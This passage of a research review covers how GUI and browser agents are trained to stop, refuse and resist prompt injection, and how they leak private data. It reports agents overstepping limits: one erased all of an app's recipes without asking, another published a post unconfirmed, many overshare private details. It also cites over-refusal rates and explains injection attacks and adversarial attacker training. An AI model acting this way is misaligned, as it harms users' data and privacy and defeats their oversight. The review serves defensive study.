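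Speed is a weaker excuse for leaving privacy safeguards out of agents that work in the background. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 14.8% of respondents called delay a critical obstacle. An automatic privacy check that adds a few seconds would hardly matter for most of these systems. Waiting for a person's approval can cause a longer delay, because that person may be away for hours.

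### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default.

"By design" means that the controller must build in suitable technical and organisational measures, when it chooses its tools and while it uses them. Which measures are suitable depends on the available technology, the cost, the purpose of the processing and the risks to people. "By default" means that, unless somebody chooses otherwise, the system uses only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This applies to how much data it collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it.

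The AEPD applied Article 25 to agents in February 2026. An organisation that gives work to an agent is choosing a means of processing data, so Article 25 covers both the type of agent and its configuration. The agent should collect only the data its work strictly needs, use it only for that purpose, and protect it at every stage, which the AEPD lists as perception, memory, reasoning and action. If a firm's agent entered an employee's passport number in an optional field, the firm would struggle to show that the disclosure was necessary.

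Article 25 of the GDPR doesn't prescribe a method, so a firm could comply by adding a filter or a permission rule without changing the model's training. The article applies to the controller, which is often a business that bought the agent, while only the model's maker may be able to retrain it. The GDPR's preamble only encourages software producers to consider data protection in their designs. The AEPD's guidance excludes the development of language models and private use at home. A company that runs an agent for consumers, as OpenAI did with Operator, will usually have duties of its own, even though a person using the agent to book a family holiday does not.

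The EU's AI Act so far adds little for an ordinary booking agent. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the high-risk duties, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, did not change.

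An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that books hotel rooms probably would not. The Act's transparency rules already apply, but telling people they are dealing with an AI doesn't limit what the AI discloses. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, mainly concerning documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk.

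The technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules are also late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding.

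The delay may affect what developers build. Eleven of the 35 people at IBM considered the consequences of breaking the rules when ranking risks. Lee and colleagues describe the GDPR and the AI Act as important catalysts.

### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities began to address agents in late 2025. Egemenoglu, a Turkish law firm, lists a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025, a report from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in January 2026, the AEPD's guidance in February and guidance from Turkey's authority in March. According to Inside Privacy, the Dutch authority also warned in February that highly autonomous agents with broad access to a system can create serious security and data protection risks. According to the trade site Forkast (2026), no EU authority other than the AEPD had published formal guidance on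 agents by September.

The ICO described compliance with data protection law as a minimum for all developers and deployers. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes its view that an agent's autonomy does not remove the organisation's responsibility. But Inside Privacy notes that the ICO did not intend its report as guidance. The news site DIGIT reports that the ICO also recognised how difficult it is to decide who in an agent's supply chain is the controller and who merely processes data on the controller's behalf. The ICO hopes to see innovations such as new ways to benchmark agents, which could help with the shortage of privacy tests.

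The AEPD warned organisations against blaming the user or supervisor for failures caused by the system's design. People who supervise an agent should have clearly assigned but limited responsibility, and their supervision does not replace the controller's own care in choosing and designing the system. A confirmation box therefore doesn't transfer the controller's legal duty to the person who clicks it.

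### The case for starting with guardrails

Many developers could say they have added safeguards by means other than training. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 70% of deployed systems used ready-made models without adjusting their weights. These teams have to rely on prompts, permissions and approval steps for any safeguard the model lacks. The researchers also found that model upgrades disrupt prompting less than they disrupt training, so a team that adds its own safety training might have to repeat it with each new model.

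These teams do use guardrails. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Six of the 20 teams interviewed limited their agents to reading data, and three ran theirs in sandboxes or simulated environments. Preventing an agent from submitting forms also prevents it from disclosing a passport number through one, regardless of its training.

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) goes further, arguing that prompt injection makes general-purpose autonomous browsing fundamentally unsafe. Vardanyan recommends that developers build specialised tools and enforce their limits in code instead of relying on the model's reasoning. As the founder of FillApp, a browser-agent company, Vardanyan has a commercial interest in the question. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner's browser tests support part of the argument, because Firefox's restrictions worked without any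 judgement by the model.

The AEPD recommends a similar starting point, known as the Rule of 2. An agent should not process untrusted content, have access to sensitive information and take automatic actions all together without human supervision. The agent in the Lisbon booking does all three, because it reads listings written by strangers, holds the user's card details and can submit forms. Its developer would have to add human supervision or restrict either the content it reads or the data it can access.

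Guardrails work best for narrow agents, and they can fail. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the user, but found that the agent could get around those permissions when tools or documents had conflicting settings. Seventeen of the 35 IBM developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models.

Starting with guardrails is still reasonable for a company that can't change the model, as long as it builds them. It is a poor defence for a company that trains an open model to operate screens, because the guardrails don't come with the published weights.

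## How can refusal, stopping and resistance to manipulation be trained?

The developer of an open model has to train into it any caution it should still have after people download it. This includes at least three behaviours: refusing harmful requests, stopping at critical points, and ignoring instructions that strangers have put on the screen. Each behaviour needs its own training examples because each requires the agent to notice something different: what the user wants, what the next click will do, or who wrote the text on the page.

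### How Microsoft taught Fara-7B to stop

*Fara-7B* describes the training process in unusual detail. Microsoft didn't ask people to demonstrate stopping. It built software that produced the examples in five steps:

1. Language models propose tasks from real web addresses. About 28% of the training tasks came from pages that Microsoft had picked to teach a particular skill, such as booking a restaurant. About 67% came from an agent that explored random sites and revised its task as it learned what each site could do. The rest were variations on existing tasks.
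2. One agent, WebSurfer, attempts the task in a browser while another, the Orchestrator, supervises. After every action, the Orchestrator reads the history and the last two screenshots and updates a short record. The record notes whether the task is finished, whether the last action worked, whether WebSurfer is going in circles, what it should do next, and whether it has reached a critical point.
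3. A critical point overrides everything else in the record. Microsoft's definition covers using personal information to complete a transaction, sending messages on the user's behalf, and doing anything hard to reverse. The software then disables every action except stopping, which leaves WebSurfer to explain why it can't continue.
4. In a small share of attempts, another model plays the user. It can approve a step, supply personal details or set a follow-up task.
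5. Three language-model judges check each finished attempt. One compares the actions with the request, one scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and one looks for claims that the screenshots don't support.

Microsoft then trained a single model, Fara-7B, to imitate WebSurfer's reasoning and actions, and added examples of refusing harmful requests. Fara-7B runs without the Orchestrator, but it learned from the explanations that WebSurfer wrote when the Orchestrator made it stop. Microsoft says these explanations help the model handle critical points it hasn't seen before.

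The process yielded 145,603 trajectories at roughly $1 each, so examples of stopping don't have to be expensive. However, the trajectories contain errors. The judges agreed with human reviewers 83.3% of the time, with a false positive rate of 16.7%. They also mainly checked whether the task had succeeded, so if the Orchestrator missed a payment page, the attempt could have entered the training data as a success.

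Microsoft tested Fara-7B's stopping on 23 tasks using replicas of popular websites. The agent stopped in time on 19. In two of the four failures it only marked an email as read, and in a third it liked a post, as the user had asked. In the fourth, which was more serious, it published a post without confirmation.

With so few tasks, 19 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 93%. The count also includes any run where the agent stopped before the critical point, so an agent that gave up too early would score well.

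Fara-7B is less prepared to continue after it stops. The simulated user could in principle approve a payment, but Microsoft states that the training data contain no behaviour beyond critical points and that the model may not behave as expected there. In the Lisbon booking, the agent could find the room and stop at the guest form, but if the user then replied "go ahead", it would have to complete a kind of step that was absent from its training data.

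### Asking, then continuing

Fara-1.5, released in June 2026, has an action for asking the user for a missing detail or permission, and can then carry on from the same page. Microsoft trained the model to complete irreversible steps once the user has approved them.

How often the agent should ask depends on the request. Awadallah and colleagues expect the agent to ask several questions if the user says only "Please book me a flight", but none if the user supplies everything at the start and says to submit the form. Training on both kinds of request guards against over-refusal as well as unauthorised purchases.

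A separate judge in the new pipeline checks this behaviour, so an example in which the agent misses a payment page is less likely to enter the training data than it was with Fara-7B.

Microsoft got its examples of continuing after approval from its six synthetic sites, where the agent could send an email or confirm a booking without affecting anyone. Fara-7B succeeded on 18.8% of new tasks from these sites, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5 succeeded on 71.8%. Awadallah and colleagues attribute Fara-7B's low score to its being trained only on the open internet. Some of its failures may also have occurred because it had learned to stop before taking actions that many of these tasks require.

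The safety results are less detailed. Microsoft repeated the stopping test on all three sizes of Fara-1.5 and found rates "in line with Fara-7B", without figures. Learning to continue after approval therefore caused no obvious loss of caution, although a test with 23 tasks could easily miss a modest decline. Microsoft also reports that, in an internal test that included planted instructions, Fara-1.5 refused harmful requests better than Fara-7B and "remains robust" to those instructions, again without figures.

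Neither Microsoft report isolates the effect of this training on task completion. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. But Microsoft also changed the base model, the agent that produced the examples, and much of the data. The comparison shows that an agent can become more capable while staying cautious, but not how many more tasks a less cautious version would have finished.

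### What a refusal example contains

A refusal example pairs a harmful request with a response that declines it. To produce these for Fara-7B, Microsoft had a language model write harmful tasks that someone could attempt on the pages shown in screenshots from ordinary trajectories. The model also wrote new tasks resembling known harmful ones, some of which came from WildGuard, a public safety dataset.

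The screenshot-based examples address the weakness that Sun and colleagues suspected in question-and-answer safety training. A request to harass someone looks different from a text-only question when it comes with an open social media page and a list of possible clicks, so refusing in that setting is closer to what the agent will have to do in use.

Fara-1.5's safety data also include instructions paired with unrelated screenshots, such as a request to press a button that isn't there. The agent should decline these instructions too, but because they are impossible to follow, not because they are harmful. These examples can reduce random clicking, but they don't teach the agent to recognise abuse. A developer who counts them as refusal data may overestimate how much the model has learned about harm.

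In Kang and colleagues' experiment, adding a small number of refusals to training examples of ordinary successes barely changed the completion rate. There is some evidence that refusals extend to unfamiliar requests, since Fara-7B also refused most of the tasks in AgentHarm-Chat, where Microsoft says it had no advantage from training on similar data. Harmful plans made of ordinary steps, like the shopping combinations in Sun and colleagues' phone study, are a harder test. An agent may recognise such a plan only halfway through, so it also needs training examples of refusing after it has begun.

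### Preference training

A planted instruction raises a different problem because the user's request is harmless. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still complete the user's task.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a language model on pairs of responses to ignore requests inserted into the text it is given. Suppose the user asks for a computer function that does what a passage describes. The passage describes a test for prime numbers, but somebody has added a question about dinosaurs at the end. Training teaches the model to prefer the secure response, which provides the prime-number function, over the insecure one, which answers the question about dinosaurs.

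The method that SecAlign uses, direct preference optimisation, makes the following loss as small as possible for each pair:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here x is the input with the planted instruction, y⁺ is the secure response and y⁻ is the insecure one. As before, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is an earlier version of it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly each pair affects the model. Before training, the two versions are identical and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the secure response and halves that of the insecure one, the loss falls to about 0.22 when β is 1.

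Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a good response but never shows the model the likely mistake. Preference training uses both the good response and the mistake, so it suits problems where the mistake is easy to predict.

The training data take little work to produce. A program takes an existing set of instructions, picks another instruction at random and inserts it into the text. No one has to label the result, because it is already clear which instruction came from the user. About 90% of SecAlign's attacks simply add the instruction, and the other 10% use a more elaborate format that imitates the boundaries between instructions, data and responses.

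SecAlign worked well against the attacks of its time, including attacks unfamiliar to the model. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking defences of this kind, reports that SecAlign reduced the success of earlier attacks, including some computer-optimised ones, to nearly zero. But *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have since bypassed Meta SecAlign, an open successor, by optimising their attacks against the trained model.

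It is also unclear how well SecAlign would transfer to a GUI agent. It separates instructions from data with special symbols and filters any copies of those symbols out of untrusted text, but a screenshot has no such boundary. The agent can't treat everything on a page as mere data either, because it often has to follow instructions on the page. For example, it couldn't book a room if it ignored "Enter your dates to see prices". SecAlign's examples are also single text responses, so they can't show how much the training would reduce an agent's ability to complete GUI tasks.

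### Fine-tuning on manipulated phone screens

In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of training on screenshots. Their benchmark, AgentHazard, places misleading content in Android apps, but only in parts of the screen that an outsider could legitimately write, such as a product description or a social media post. The content is meant to make the agent click something, leave the app or end the task early.

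The researchers took 840 single-step tasks on screenshots from popular apps and used four-fifths of them for training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model on which Microsoft built Fara-7B, to choose the correct actions on clean screens, and another to do so on screens with misleading content. They then tested both copies and the original model on the remaining tasks.

| Training | Correct on clean screens | Correct on manipulated screens | Misled |
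|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.3% | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| Clean screens | 49.5% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Manipulated screens | 50.8% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better on clean screens but also much easier to mislead. Following the text on a clean screen never causes problems, so the model doesn't learn from these examples to doubt what it reads. This result, from an agent that sees screenshots, is further evidence that training agents to complete tasks can weaken their caution.

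Training on manipulated screens undid most of that damage without reducing accuracy on clean screens. But the model still followed misleading content more often than the original model did. A developer who compared it only with the ordinary fine-tuned version would see a 13-point improvement and miss the 5-point deterioration from the original.

The test tasks were new to the model, but the misleading content followed the same patterns as in training. Liu and colleagues don't report testing the trained model against other kinds of attack. A separate experiment suggests that variety matters, since showing an untrained agent several kinds of misleading content at once misled it in 83.3% of cases, far more often than any single kind did. That experiment covered only 18 tasks, and all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

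One case also shows why resistance and stopping work better together. Researchers asked an agent to delete a recipe, and the app displayed a false message that the task was infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data, including every recipe, without asking for permission. An agent with good critical-point training might have believed the message but stopped before erasing the data.

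### Training against an attacker that learns

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once the agent can resist them. Adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the fixed set with a second model, which searches for new attacks while the agent learns to withstand them. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi et al., October 2026) uses this method and trains both models on simulated web pages.

A large language model simulates the web. It reads the agent's last action and writes a plausible next page as a text list of elements. This lets the attacker alter any page without changing a real site. Another language model judges whether the agent completed its task. The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

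In the first stage there are no attacks. A third model proposes form-filling tasks and earns the highest reward for those that the agent completes about half the time. If the agent completes a share p of its attempts, the basic reward is

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

A task scores 1 if the agent completes it half the time and 0 if the agent always or never completes it, so the tasks become harder as the agent improves.

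In the second stage, the attacker chooses an instruction and when to insert it. The researchers first record several attempts without an attack, then replay each one with the instruction added. The attacker's reward is the share of successful attempts that turn into failures, minus a penalty for repeating itself. If the agent succeeded in six of eight recorded attempts and the attack made three of those six fail, the reward would be 0.5 before the penalty.

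The agent then practises on a mixture of new attacks, older attacks and clean tasks. The older attacks help it retain what it has already learned, and the clean tasks help keep it from becoming too suspicious to work. This setup could also help with rare hazards, which larger penalties failed to address in Dong and colleagues' experiments, because an attacker model makes hazards common during training.

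The researchers tested the agent on 150 tasks, first without attacks, then against three versions of the attacker from training, and finally against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model not used in training. The figures are the shares of tasks the judge considered complete.

| Training | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
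| First stage only | 79.3% | 54.3% | not run |
| Both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

The agent improved both at ordinary tasks and under attack, and some of the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar attacker. But Kimi-K3, limited to one planted instruction per attempt, still prevented the agent from completing more than two-thirds of its tasks.

About two-thirds of the gain against the training attackers came from the first stage, in which the agent never saw an attack. Better general ability evidently helps an agent keep to its task under attack, but it isn't essential. When Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage, the final agent completed 57.0% of tasks under attack, almost the same as with both stages, but only 76.7% when there was no attack.

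These percentages come from a simulation with lenient scoring. The judge counted 74.9% of the original model's clean attempts as successful, but the same model succeeded on only 25.6% of the same tasks in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form. The first stage raised that to 44.4%, so the model's ability also improved outside the simulation. The researchers didn't test resistance to attacks in the browser, and the agent read text throughout, so the results don't show how well an agent working from screenshots would resist a forged dialog box.

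Another limitation is that Hashmi and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the agent completes its task. An agent that filled in the form correctly but sent the user's details elsewhere might still pass the judge. They didn't measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

They do cite related work on agents that see images. DMAST (March 2026) trains a multimodal web agent and its attacker against each other but keeps the training tasks fixed.

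### Correcting the agent's reasoning

In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to correct it. Most GUI agents write down a thought before each action, and an unsafe plan often appears there first. The second model reads the thought along with the screenshot and rewrites the thought if necessary. The agent then bases its action on the new thought. For example, if the agent was about to upload a folder to a public website, the corrected thought might be to check the folder for private files first.

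MirrorGuard lets the agent carry on once it has checked, unlike a safeguard that blocks the action. Its text resembles the prefix that Hahm and colleagues used to restore refusals, but MirrorGuard writes a new text for each situation.

The training data came from a simulated computer that exists only as text. A language model predicted the effect of each action, while ordinary software kept track of files and windows so that a deleted file stayed deleted. The researchers had an agent attempt risky tasks in this simulation. Another model then marked the agent's unsafe thoughts and wrote corrections, such as refusing outright or stopping to ask the user. This produced 24,383 examples, 39% of which were safe thoughts that needed no change. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them took about two and a half hours on four high-end chips.

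This training used no screenshots, yet MirrorGuard worked on agents operating real interfaces. The researchers tested it on two existing benchmarks, RiOSWorld and OS-Harm, which cover harmful requests, planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. They also measured how often it made the agent refuse harmless tasks, using a set of 39.

| Agent | Unsafe on RiOSWorld | Unsafe on OS-Harm | Harmless tasks refused |
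|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 66.5% → 13.0% | 30.0% → 1.8% | 5.1% |
| GUI-Owl | 57.1% → 19.2% | 30.0% → 6.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.3% → 6.3% | 27.9% → 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.2% → 14.5% | 5.5% → 0.0% | 7.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the specialised training. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a general model ten times larger to correct UI-TARS-1.5, with instructions but no specialised training, the agent was still unsafe in 48.4% of RiOSWorld cases.

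How the corrections affect task completion is unknown. The researchers counted false refusals instead, because some of the agents completed so few tasks to begin with that a change would have been hard to detect. But the false refusal rate doesn't include tasks that fail for other reasons. For example, a corrected agent may stop to inspect files so often that it runs out of steps.

None of the benchmark tasks appeared in the training data, so the gains extended to unseen cases. Those cases were not entirely unfamiliar, though, because the researchers had designed MirrorGuard to cover the types of risk in these two benchmarks. They also left out RiOSWorld's two phishing categories, because the fake websites differed from the real ones only in their addresses and the email tests relied on a live account that the researchers couldn't reliably reset. These were reasonable grounds, but the results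 don't cover phishing, which was the threat in Chen and colleagues' original example.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the corrector directly, with text claiming that the action was safe and needed no correction. The trained corrector's unsafe rate rose only from 6.7% to 10.0%, while the untrained corrector's rose from 33% to 63%. The attack used a single fixed message. An attacker who could revise the message after each failure, as in *AdvSim2Real*, would be a much harder test.

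MirrorGuard did worst on the tasks where privacy was most directly at stake. These involved uploading code to GitHub, a public code-hosting site, and the agent could upload private files along with the code. MirrorGuard reduced the unsafe rate on these tasks from 100% to 41.2% for both UI-TARS-1.5 and a general model. On tasks where the screen contained misleading text, the same two agents had unsafe rates of 12% and 4% with MirrorGuard. One possible reason for the difference is that a forged message may look suspicious on the screen, while a private file looks like any other file until the agent opens it.

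MirrorGuard is a trained model, but it acts as a guardrail for another agent and has to be installed separately. It also needs access to that agent's reasoning before each action, and commercial products such as Operator don't give outsiders that access.

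## How can private data be protected at each step of an agent's work?

An agent can leak private data on a legitimate website while doing what its user asked. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which tests privacy in multi-step tasks, reports that most leaks happen on steps where the agent completes its task but tells the recipient more than it should.

Suppose Ana asks an agent on her phone to book a skin check at a clinic. The clinic needs her name, date of birth, phone number and insurance number, but the agent may also come across details the clinic doesn't need in her messages and calendar, such as her divorce, therapy sessions and other appointments. The phone sends screenshots containing these details to a model. The model uses them in its reasoning, types some of them into the clinic's form, and may leave copies in logs or memory.

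### Capturing the screen

Mobile agents take screenshots throughout a task (*PriMobiBench*, 2026), so an agent that opens Ana's calendar to find a free morning also captures her therapy session on Thursday. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this incidental visual privacy exposure. The private content is irrelevant to the task but appears on the same screen as something the agent needs.

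The simplest protection is to collect less data. A scaffold could capture only the clinic's app instead of the whole screen, and request only the free times from the calendar instead of opening it, much as in the AEPD's guest-list example. But an agent that works through the screen often has to open a page to see what it contains, so some private content will end up in the screenshots.

### Hiding private regions before upload

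Many agents send their screenshots to a large model on a company's servers. If the whole agent ran on the phone, Ana's data would leave the phone only when the agent entered it on the clinic's form. But models small enough for a phone are usually less capable. As a compromise, a small model on the phone can find and hide the private regions of a screenshot, and a larger remote model can plan the next step from the masked version.

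*GUIGuard-Bench* tests both parts of this arrangement. Its annotators gave each private region a risk level, a category and a label for whether the task needed it. The researchers asked eight models to find the regions and assign the same labels. These are averages across the models:

| Measure | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot contained private content | 89.0% | 63.3% |
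| Private items found | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Private items found and labelled correctly in every respect | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The models usually detected that a phone screen contained something private, but they missed nearly half of the individual private items. On PCs, where screens hold more text, they missed about 86%. The scoring required a close match in both text and position, so masks based on the models' answers might cover somewhat more private data than the models were credited with finding. Ten annotators who labelled the same tasks didn't fully agree on what was private either. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

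Next, the researchers hid the regions the annotators had marked and compared each model's plan with the one it made from the original screenshot. A judge model scored the similarity from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.68, but the open GUI-Owl-7B averaged 1.78 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B only 0.55. Masking also made clicks less accurate. On 970 Android screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Pro clicked the right element 97.9% of the time before masking and 77.5% once black boxes covered the private regions. A real system would do worse, because its masks would come from a model that misses many items and sometimes hides the wrong ones.

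Those tests replayed recorded screens, so they don't measure how often agents complete tasks. In a separate live test on phone tasks, hiding only high-risk information reduced the success rate moderately, and also hiding medium- and low-risk information reduced it substantially. Keeping the information needed for the task visible helped, but the success rate stayed well below that of an unprotected agent.

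CAPED tries to limit this loss by deciding what to hide according to the task:

1. Before the task starts, a small language model on the phone lists what the agent needs to see, such as next week in Ana's calendar. It also replaces names in her request with placeholders.
2. For each screenshot, CAPED identifies the app and picks a default, which is to show everything, hide images, or hide both images and text.
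3. It divides the screen into pieces of text, icons and images, and reveals the hidden pieces that match the task's needs.
4. It sends the edited screenshot to the remote model. If the agent later needs a hidden region, CAPED can reveal it temporarily and log the decision.

Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and scored how much an observer could infer from the screenshots of successful runs. The score fell from 0.766 without protection to 0.268 with CAPED. Hiding only the sensitive text left it at 0.752, probably because photos, faces and health widgets still revealed a lot. GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 of 116 ordinary Android tasks without CAPED and 64 with it.

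Ana might get less protection than these figures suggest. The CAPED prototype shows everything in apps it doesn't cover, so a clinic's own app could go unprotected.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user make some of these decisions. Its browser add-on uses a language model on the user's own device to find private information on a page. The add-on hides less sensitive items by default and lists them in a panel, where the user can release them. For highly sensitive items, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny".

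PrivWeb detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4%, and with 100% accuracy for some types, including addresses and health information. Fourteen people then tried it on travel, shopping, search and entertainment tasks. They felt their privacy was at less risk and were more satisfied than with a version that only notified them or one that neither notified them nor masked their data, and they reported no extra mental effort. These results cover the users' experience and don't show how many tasks an agent would fail because of the masking.

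Ana would have to release her insurance number anyway, because the clinic needs it, but placeholders could also keep it from the remote model. The model could output a command to type "insurance number", and the phone could fill in the digits.

### Deciding what to share

Once the model has Ana's data, it has to work out which details belong in the booking. Data minimisation is the principle of using personal information only if the task requires it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow this principle in 246 tasks on copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Each task came with a fictional chat, email thread or note that mixed useful details with irrelevant private ones. The researchers counted a leak if any irrelevant private detail appeared in the agent's actions. Leak rates ranged from 9.8% of tasks for Anthropic's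 computer-use agent to 45.9% for GPT-4o mini. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models still leak private data on later, harder tests. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, to-do lists and other personal apps. Each of the 117 scenarios specifies what the agent must share and what it must withhold. In one, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent followed the request literally and sent all 12 items, including errands involving a vet, a plumber and a dry-cleaner, which most people would have left out of a status update.

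Twelve of the 15 agents leaked private data in more than half of the scenarios, and how well an agent did the task was a poor predictor of whether it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests.

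In that comparison, the agents read a text description of the apps. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the actual interface. Opus 4.7 leaked private data in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 8 of 10. The samples are small, but there is no sign in these results that agents are more careful when they work through a screen.

The newest results come from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and travel sites. The agents sent commands directly to the software instead of clicking. The table shows seven of the combinations, with one run per task.

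| Model and scaffold | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.6, Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% |

These rates help rank agents but don't estimate how often agents leak private data in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to make agents more likely to overshare and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks. The scaffold affects the leak rate too, which was 11 percentage points higher for Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

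The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average, they leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time, booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. They also leaked medical conditions and treatment history less often than more general information. This puts Ana at risk because her skin clinic appointment is a booking detail that also reveals medical information. An agent might protect her diagnosis but still tell her manager that she will be at the clinic on Tuesday morning.

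### Filling in the form

Agents leak private data most often when a task lets them write free text. In *AgentDAM*, at least one agent leaked on 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, 22 of the 42 that involved a contact form, and only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. On the clinic's form, the date-of-birth box leaves little room for extra details, but under "Reason for visit" the agent could summarise everything it knows about Ana's health.

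Agents also disclose information by clicking. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Amazon and eBay with requests that mixed shopping needs with irrelevant facts about the user. As an illustration, they describe an agent that searches only for glucose test strips but then clicks a filter for divorce party supplies. The site can infer the divorce from that click, even though the agent never typed the word.

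A filter that checks only typed text will miss anything an agent discloses through clicks. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on Amazon using the Browser Use scaffold, they counted 905 explicit disclosures through clicks and other navigation and 182 through typing. They tested only older OpenAI models, so newer agents may behave differently.

Removing irrelevant details before the agent starts can prevent both kinds of disclosure. Roh and colleagues used a language model to remove them and checked the results by hand. In Browser Use, the success rate rose in five of six task groups, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell by 3.3 points in the sixth. Protecting privacy therefore needn't make an agent less useful, at least when someone can tell in advance which details are irrelevant.

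Automatic filters have done worse. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried filtering the data before the task and the output after it, and found neither satisfactory. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model edit each draft before the agent sent it. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2% on average, but the share of outputs containing everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The editing model had no information about the task, so it removed details the recipient needed.

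Data minimisation also has to limit what the agent can access. If Ana's agent receives only the details the clinic needs but can still open her inbox, it may search there when the form requires something else. *GapLeak* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of data minimisation in general.

### Handing the screen to the user

For the most sensitive fields, the agent can hand control back to Ana. She logs in to the patient portal or types her insurance number herself, so the data never has to reach the model. When the agent instead asks for permission at a critical point, it usually enters the data itself afterwards. A handover works only if the scaffold takes no screenshots until Ana has finished and the page doesn't display the number afterwards.

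*ReInAgent* (2025) uses a prompt that requires the agent to explain the problem and ask the user to operate the phone directly when privacy or security is at stake.

The agent first has to recognise the screens where this is necessary, and developers need examples to teach it. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026), in *GUI agent*, a short workshop paper from June, describe a system for finding such examples. It starts from one demonstrated task. A language model called the explorer proposes new requests and predicts the steps and screens that each would involve. A second agent carries out the requests on an emulated Android phone, and the results become training data for the explorer. The explorer's reward has this form:

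R = query novelty × (step novelty + category score)

The category score is higher for requests that lead to sensitive screens, so the explorer scores highest for unfamiliar requests that involve new steps and sensitive screens. For instance, starting from a demonstration of Ana's booking, it might propose changing her payment card or downloading her medical record.

Over three rounds of training, the explorer ran out of new requests sooner each time, after about 160, 100 and 70 requests. Nayak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that it was covering the range of sensitive requests. It could also mean that the model could no longer generate new ones, even if more existed. Ordinary screens became more frequent in later rounds, which fits either explanation. The paper offers a source of training data, but the researchers didn't test whether an agent trained on it recognises sensitive screens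 or hands over in time.

Developers also have to decide how often an agent should hand control to the user. Tang and colleagues found that repeated confirmations burdened users, and they recommend letting either the user or the agent start a handover. They also want the agent to show what it has checked, such as hidden fees or privacy terms, so the user can make an informed decision.

### Logs, memory and training data

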